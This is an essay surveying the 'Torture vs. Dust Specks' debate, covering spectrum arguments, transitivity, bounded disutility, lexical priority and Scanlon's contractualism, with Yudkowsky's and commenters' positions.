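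Whether harm to a copy counts separately is a difficult question. The pigeonhole post describes a computer that runs an artificial mind on chips made of two identical layers separated by a thin insulating film. Without the film, the two layers become one machine with thicker wires, and it seems absurd that this could halve the number of minds that matter. A commenter answered by imagining a bomb that has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, depending on a single quantum event. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the Earth would survive in one branch and not in the other. If copies do not count, destroying it would do no harm, because everyone who died would have a duplicate elsewhere. The post's author replied that the universe would branch with or without the bomb, so the bomb would still reduce the number of survivors.

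Ignoring copies would favour SPECKS only if the crowd consisted of the same few people repeated, which nothing in Yudkowsky's post suggests. If the 3^^^3 people include every possible being, counting each being once still leaves 10^(3×10^31) specks. That is far more than the 10^18 or so needed to equal the torture on the earlier assumptions, and more than any other break-even number in that calculation.

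The pigeonhole post also draws a practical lesson from how easily people overlook the copies. Someone who knows they make mistakes with huge numbers could adopt a safeguard, such as rejecting any calculation that approves torture to prevent dust specks. Similarly, an autopilot may try to minimise passengers' discomfort within a fixed limit on acceleration. Such a safeguard is sensible for someone who might act on a faulty calculation, but it does not settle which outcome would be worse if the calculation were correct.

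### The inkblot and the follow-up post

James Bach compared the dilemma to an inkblot. He argued that any meaning people saw in it came from their own minds, because Yudkowsky had left too many crucial variables unspecified. He concluded that no right answer was possible and that a serious person would have to learn more before proceeding.

Yudkowsky responded to this kind of comment in "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation". He agreed with the people who had chosen TORTURE and had some sympathy for those who had chosen SPECKS, but he could not support people who stated no preference after calling the question meaningless, calling all morality arbitrary or asking for more information. He argued that anyone who answers gives something up. People who choose SPECKS give up their claim to a certain kind of utilitarianism, and may worry that others will accuse them of failing to understand large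 numbers. People who choose TORTURE accept an outcome with torture in it.

He predicted that most of the commenters who had stated no preference had seen a specific answer and flinched away from it, perhaps for only a fraction of a second, before they started questioning the dilemma. He meant that their thoughts had begun to move towards an uncomfortable conclusion, not that they secretly held an opinion.

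Yudkowsky compared this to experts who list the pros and cons of stem-cell research and then gravely call for more debate. Taking either side would draw angry protests, but nobody can object to debate. Similarly, someone uneasy about the evidence for evolution can ask for another billion fossils. He thought a person who avoided every awkward issue this way could "maintain a whole religion" in their mind.

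He advised choosing the least bad answer, filling in missing information with plausible assumptions or probabilities, and only then looking for a way out. Until people have a provisional answer, he argued, discomfort distracts them and tempts them to confuse the issue. He accepted that suspending judgment is sometimes wise, "for an hour, not a year", but not when every answer is uncomfortable.

One reader who had said the question was not ready to be answered was disappointed, and wrote that solving real moral dilemmas always involves their context. Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought of himself as a philosopher and that problems in nature come with even vaguer descriptions. He admired the people who had supplied their own assumptions, because they had exposed themselves to criticism. If the reader really found the question too confused to answer, he would accept that, but he would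 still challenge them to fill in the gaps and state a preference.

Another commenter denied any obligation to choose and raised questions that the thought experiment leaves unanswered. They asked whether everyone would get the specks anyway if the victim died of natural causes after 49 years, whether the chooser could ask for volunteers, and why the chooser should believe whoever was offering the choice. The commenter would gladly volunteer for the Earth's share of the torture, which is fifty years multiplied by seven billion and divided by 3^^^3.

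J Thomas described a prisoner whose Gestapo captors demand that he choose which of two relatives they will assault, then assault both anyway. Yudkowsky thought the prisoner should quickly choose the less bad option and keep looking for an escape. A third commenter said this missed the point, because the captors were not offering a real choice. Likewise, nobody could have good reason to believe that their decision would affect 3^^^3 people. This would be an excellent reason to distrust a stranger who offered the choice, but people can answer a hypothetical question about which outcome would be worse without believing the offer.

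Yudkowsky called his prediction about flinching falsifiable but did not say how anyone could test it. The commenters' reports are mixed. One described a moral intuition that had "crashed", and wondered why it was wrong to explore the problem for a while when there was no deadline. Another chose SPECKS provisionally and, as part of reaching an answer, asked how many specks each person already had and how many other people would face the same choice. After working through the mathematics, this commenter switched tentatively to TORTURE.

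The best evidence for the flinch came from a later commenter who seemed to be "flinching away from both answers" and spent more than half an hour on the problem. Unable to decide whether to judge a population by its total happiness or by its least happy member, the commenter replaced the torture with one slap in the face, and chose the slap over 3^^^3 specks. Someone who counted specks as nothing, or judged a population only by its worst-off member, would have chosen the specks. To find out whether the same reasoning extended to torture, the commenter then looked for a series of injuries between a slap and torture, each only finitely worse than the one before.

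## Can tiny harms to different people add up to something worse than torture?

Someone can accept that a speck is a harm and still doubt that 3^^^3 specks make one enormous harm. Paul Gowder argued that TORTURE looks obvious only to people who accept three claims:

- Pleasures and pains add up without difficulty across times, places and people.
- All pleasures and pains lie on one scale, so enough of any pain can equal or exceed a given amount of any other.
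- We ought to choose the world with more pleasure and less pain.

He called each of these "hotly, hotly contested", and said that almost nobody who had thought seriously about them believed all three.

The commenter Tom replied that the first claim is stronger than the argument needs, because "any slight tendency of aggregation" would be enough. Suppose the badness of N specks grows only as the hundredth root of N. It would then take 2^100 people to make the specks twice as bad as one speck, but 3^^^3 specks would still be far worse than the torture. Tom saw three ways to challenge the third claim, including valuing something like health instead of pleasure and not caring about other people. He thought none of them affected the dilemma. He left out people who refuse on principle to torture anyone for the sake of a better outcome, but Yudkowsky had only asked which outcome readers would prefer.

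Another commenter, who had studied moral philosophy for many years, agreed with Hanson and Yudkowsky and knew professional philosophers who would too. This commenter said the conclusion followed from transitivity and a series of comparisons that nearly everyone finds plausible, and did not depend on a theory of pain. Transitivity means that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. The commenter cited a paper that Gaverick Matheny had linked earlier in the thread.

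### Norcross's headaches

The paper was probably the philosopher Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997), which fits the description. Norcross asked whether one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Many people say it is, but few would say the same of a mild ankle sprain, because billions of headaches seem worse than one sprain. Enough sprains seem worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some mutilation that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. If "worse than" is transitive, some finite number of headaches is worse than a death.

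Norcross addressed the argument to consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes. They have to conclude that killing one innocent person to prevent enough headaches is permissible. Other philosophers can agree that enough headaches are worse than one death and still hold that the killing is wrong.

Norcross also argued that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, but most people do not think the country is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. He denied that it matters whether anyone can identify the victims, because a governor who drops a hydrogen bomb on a city's few unknown survivors does the same wrong as one who finds out their names first. But the cases differ in another way, since drivers who die because of a higher limit had also enjoyed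 the convenience of driving faster, whereas the torture victim gets nothing from the absence of specks.

### From torture to specks in small steps

The commenter Recovering irrationalist gave a similar argument, now usually called the spectrum argument, for the dilemma itself. It has four premises:

1. A googolplex people tortured for some length of time is worse than one person tortured for 0.00001% longer.
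2. A googolplex people who each get some number of specks in a lifetime is worse than one person who gets twice as many.
3. A googolplex people who get a speck every second of their lives is worse than one person horribly tortured for the shortest time anyone can experience.
4. "Worse than" is transitive.

If the shortest experience lasts a tenth of a second, it takes about 235 million steps to get down to that from fifty years. Yudkowsky called this a much stronger version of the arguments he would have given, and suggested multiplying the number of people by a googol (10^100) at each step instead. The torture steps then require about 10^(23.5 billion) people, and the few dozen speck steps add almost nothing to the exponent. The total is still below 3^^4, let alone 3^^^3.

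Yudkowsky used the argument himself in "Circular Altruism" (January 2008), which begins with a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Many people prefer the certainty, but prefer the gamble when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths. The gamble saves 450 people on average, and Yudkowsky advised readers to "shut up and multiply". He then asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for a googol people each to be tortured for one second less than that. Anyone who thinks the second is worse can keep shortening or weakening the harm and multiplying the victims by a googol until the harm is only a dust speck. A googolplex is large enough to allow 10^98 such multiplications. He compared people who accept every step but deny that the specks are worse than the torture to someone driving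 from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, who may enjoy the drive but isn't getting anywhere.

A later commenter's version is easier to follow. It starts with everyone on Earth getting a speck, which seems worse than one person briefly hearing quiet television static. Everyone hearing static seems worse than one person getting a light flick on the palm. After 10,000 such steps, the comparison is between everyone on Earth being tortured for 25 years and one person being tortured for fifty. Each step multiplies the number of victims by 7 billion, so the number of specks needed is

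(7 × 10^9)^10,000 ≈ 10^98,451

This number has fewer than 100,000 digits, while 3^^4 has 3.6 trillion.

These arguments also need an assumption that philosophers call separability. The commenter reasoned that if one person hearing static is less bad than 7 billion people getting specks, then n people hearing static is less bad than 7 billion × n people getting specks, because this is the same comparison repeated n times. That follows only if the repetitions are separable, meaning that the badness of each does not depend on the others.

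### Denying transitivity

Gowder first replied to Recovering irrationalist that he did not see why moral judgments had to be transitive. Recovering irrationalist conceded that some might not be, but thought judgments about which of two outcomes contains less suffering should be.

Some philosophers have defended Gowder's position. Larry Temkin used Stuart Rachels's example of a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of excruciating torture, and each later life contains slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long as in the life before. The last contains only a mild hangnail, for about 32 million years. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet the first seems worse than the last, so Temkin rejected the transitivity of "worse than". Norcross distrusted the comparison between the first and last lives because nobody can imagine 32 million years of anything. Two years is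 the same fraction of such a life as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life.

Norcross also showed that rejecting transitivity can leave someone with no best choice. A trolley driver can send three runaway cars down one of three tracks. The first would mean one death, the second a million broken legs and the third ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. Bentham's Bulldog adds the "money pump" argument. Someone whose preferences go round in a circle will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with what they started with, three pennies poorer. People can avoid this by refusing some of the swaps, but then their choice between two options depends on the swaps they have already made or what they expect to be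 offered next.

Bentham's Bulldog credits Pummer with a puzzle that arises even without transitivity, when each harm in the series is compared directly with the original torture. Enough slightly milder tortures would be worse than the original, but on the SPECKS view, no number of dust specks would be. So somewhere in the series, enough people suffering one pain would be worse than the torture, but no number suffering a very slightly milder pain would be.

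### Where could the break be?

Some people accept such a break. The commenter Zubon compared pain to cooking. A lasagne left in the oven long enough at 350 degrees will burn as badly as one at 700, but Zubon doubted that any length of time at 75 degrees would burn it. A defender of TORTURE replied that this view needs an exact dividing line. If the line fell at ten seconds of torture, torturing 3^^^3 people for 9.99 seconds would be better than torturing one person for 10.01 seconds.

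One later commenter suggested that the line falls where pain becomes unbearable. A reader called Raph suggested something similar in 2026, and *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replies that whether a pain is bearable may depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room. It seems strange that changing a light bulb could matter more than torturing a googolplex extra people slightly less intensely.

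Avi Parrack pointed out that nature has many thresholds. If someone keeps adding water to a thimble while warming it very slightly, the water will eventually boil away and leave the thimble empty. Bentham's Bulldog replied that boiling has a physical cause, while nothing comparable happens to the badness of a pain when it becomes slightly milder. This reply is fair if the experience changes as little as the temperature does, but if the experience changed abruptly at some point, a large moral difference there would be less surprising.

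But a line between intensities would not be enough. We could replace a ten-minute pain just above the line with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that each last one second less, then do the same to each of those pains, and so on until they last only a second. We could then replace each one-second pain with ten minutes of pain just below the line. If every change makes things worse, enough pains below the line are worse than the original pain above it. To avoid this conclusion, someone who believes in the line must also reject one of the changes in duration, or deny that ten minutes just below the line is worse than one second just above it.

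### Bounded disutility

One commenter answered Tom with a formula in which extra specks always make things worse but never become as bad as one torture. With T people tortured and S people specked, the total disutility is

D = 10 × T/(T + 1) + S/(S + 1)

In one formula for adding up harms, one torture scores 10 × 1/2 = 5. One speck scores 0.5, a million specks score 0.999999, and no number of specks reaches 1. Tom objected that capping the total for specks below the score for one torture assumes the answer. The commenter g replied that every such formula favours one answer or the other, so TORTURE's supporters assume just as much when they leave out the cap.

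The formula also allows a reply to the spectrum argument without a sharp break or a failure of transitivity. Suppose there are ninety steps from torture to specks, and the maximum score falls by 0.1 at each step, from 10 to 1. One torture scores 5. A googol slightly milder tortures score almost 9.9, so the first step makes things worse, as Yudkowsky expected. But a googol squared people suffering the next harm score only about 9.8, which is slightly better, and the total keeps falling until it is close to 1. At each step, a googol people suffering the milder harm is still worse than one person suffering the harsher one. The formula is inconsistent only with the assumption that multiplying the number of people by a googol still makes the milder harm worse when many people already suffer the harsher one. Temkin had proposed a similar scale, with two years of torture scoring 7 and a hangnail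 never more than 1, and Norcross objected that a series in which every life is worse than the last cannot go from 7 to below 1.

Yudkowsky's objection was aimed at this dependence on other people. He asked whether he could control the preferences of someone who used such a formula by keeping a googol people in a sealed box in the next galaxy, already being tortured or specked. With this formula, he could:

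| Already tortured | Already specked | One more torture adds | 3^^^3 more specks add | Less bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | almost 1 | SPECKS |
| 2 | 0 | 0.83 | almost 1 | TORTURE |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00001 | almost 1 | TORTURE |
| 1,000 | 8 billion | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | SPECKS |

In the third row, even a single speck would add 0.5, about 50,000 times as much as another person's torture.

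Counting only the people whom the choice affects would eliminate the sealed-box case, but the problem would remain. Given a choice between torturing 1,001 people and torturing 1,000 different people plus putting a speck in one person's eye, someone using the formula would torture the 1,001. Bentham's Bulldog made the same objection to Dagher's bounded view, and added that the view does not really capture the intuition behind SPECKS. Most people who choose SPECKS think that no number of harms as bad as the first speck could outweigh torture. But the first speck scores 0.5, so eleven harms that bad would add up to 5.5. One reader replied that every speck could be equally bad in itself if the scale of overall value is not linear. That may preserve the intuition about specks, but the thousand-and-first torture would still count for just as little.

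Some commenters argued that disutility has to be bounded. One said that an unbounded measure exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Another said that an agent with N bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^N levels of badness. The first claim is disputed, and the second is about what an agent can represent, which may differ from how bad things are. Even if both are right, the limit for specks could still be higher than the badness of one torture, in which case a bounded measure would favour TORTURE.

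### Lexical priority

A lexical ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. If torture has lexical priority over specks, the outcome with fewer tortures is always better, and specks matter only when the number of tortures is equal. Under this ranking, the thousandth torture is as important as the first. One commenter proposed a version in which pain is bad in itself and inconvenience is bad only when it leads to pain.

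Yudkowsky accepted that ranking harms in tiers was defensible, but in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* he argued that nobody lives this way. Almost every choice slightly changes the risk of something terrible, so the upper tier would decide everything and thinking about the lower tier would be wasted effort. He cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig's example of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If they gave strict priority to their First Law, which forbids letting a human come to harm, their behaviour would never reflect the other two. Yudkowsky also noted that people who call health priceless buy the cheapest insurance.

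This is a strong objection to absolute priority in everyday decisions. The lower tier would matter only if very small risks in each direction cancelled exactly, so it isn't enough to reply that they roughly cancel. A more promising reply gives priority only to harms that are certain or reasonably likely. People could then scratch an itchy nose and still choose SPECKS over certain torture, but they would need a rule for many small risks that together make torture almost certain.

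Norcross also argued against the priority of torture by comparing two lives. The first is very long and worth living overall despite two years of excruciating torture. The second contains nothing like torture, but has tasteless food, a tedious job, a lumpy bed and a permanent hangnail. If the second life is not worth living, it is worse than the first, so enough minor suffering and deprivation can outweigh torture. The example assumes that good years can make up for the torture, which someone who gives torture absolute priority would probably deny.

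### One person at a time

Another approach is to compare the victim with each of the other people separately. A commenter cited the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that people can object to a principle only because of what it would mean for them individually. He imagined a man called Jones who is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection comparable to his.

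Scanlon let numbers count when the harms are equally serious, and he considered counting them when one harm is somewhat less serious but still close enough to matter. Someone might use this to stop the spectrum argument, since each harm is close to the next but a speck is not close to torture. As an account of which outcome is worse, this leads back to Norcross's trolley case. But Scanlon's theory is about what people owe each other. Someone could accept it, rescue Jones, and still think that enough disappointed viewers would be a worse outcome than his suffering.

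A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* also refused to combine harms to different people. The commenter thought one person could rationally accept a small enough risk of torture to avoid a speck, but denied that a speck in Alice's eye could be measured against one in Bob's. The chooser would instead have to compare the two worlds as wholes, and might prefer the specks because they are fairer. Fairness is a reason to choose SPECKS, but it has to be a very strong one to outweigh any number of harms.

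A reader commenting on *revisiting torture vs dust specks*, a later Less Wrong post, also insisted on "counting people one at a time". The reader argued that anyone who could spare a stranger fifty years of torture by getting a speck should do so, and that those who would refuse don't deserve much sympathy. Several people in the original thread had proposed asking everyone for permission or holding a vote.

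This argument justifies too much. Many people would accept a broken finger to save a stranger from fifty years of torture, and perhaps they ought to. If only individual willingness matters, 3^^^3 broken fingers would also be better than one torture. The reader who made the argument saw this problem. They admitted they had no good way to draw the line, and doubted that it lay at whatever discomfort they would personally refuse. Consent could also support choosing TORTURE, since one commenter who chose it had volunteered to be the victim so that nobody else would get a speck.

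A reader of the 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog asked whether a catastrophe can happen if nobody experiences one. Another replied that most people would call the painless death of all life on Earth a catastrophe. This example shows that an outcome can be terrible without being terrible to live through. But each person in it still loses their life, which is a much larger loss than the moment's comfort lost to a dust speck.

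### Yudkowsky's answer to Gowder

Gowder had also complained that Yudkowsky relied on utilitarian intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky agreed that he relied on intuitions but said there is nothing else to argue from. Without them, he wrote, "you're left with a rock". He thought people should use their intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions to correct the first reactions that lead them in circles.

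He argued that harms add up because the value of saving one life here does not depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the universe, so three lives are worth 1 + 1 + 1. He described an experiment in which people gave much more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, although the treatment cost the same. He asked why, if the other seven children made helping the first less valuable, the billions of children elsewhere would not do so too.

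This is separability again, the best support for Gowder's first claim. It is very plausible for lives saved in distant places. But some opponents of adding harms would give up separability before they accepted torture, and Yudkowsky did not show that they would be contradicting themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to trust the principle over the case. If intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. But the intuition behind SPECKS also covers many cases, including Norcross's headaches, Temkin's hangnail and Scanlon's football match. It can also be stated as the principle that no number of trivial harms to different people is worse than a terrible harm to one.

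### What do philosophers think?

Bentham's Bulldog wrote the essay partly in response to Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Yudkowsky, who had summarised the dilemma and added that "most philosophers would vehemently object to this conclusion". Bentham's Bulldog calls this misleading because Torres left out Yudkowsky's arguments, and because every answer to the spectrum argument has some consequence that sounds absurd. Bentham's Bulldog also names three non-utilitarian philosophers who choose torture: Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson.

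Neither of them cited a survey. Torres may be right about the majority, since three names are too few to disprove the claim, and Gowder had said much the same in 2007. But Norcross had already defended a similar conclusion in a leading journal, and the philosophically trained commenter said Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* did too. Counting supporters also leaves out how uncertain people are. Dagher, who argues for bounded disutility and rejects TORTURE, puts the probability that harms simply add up at about 40%.
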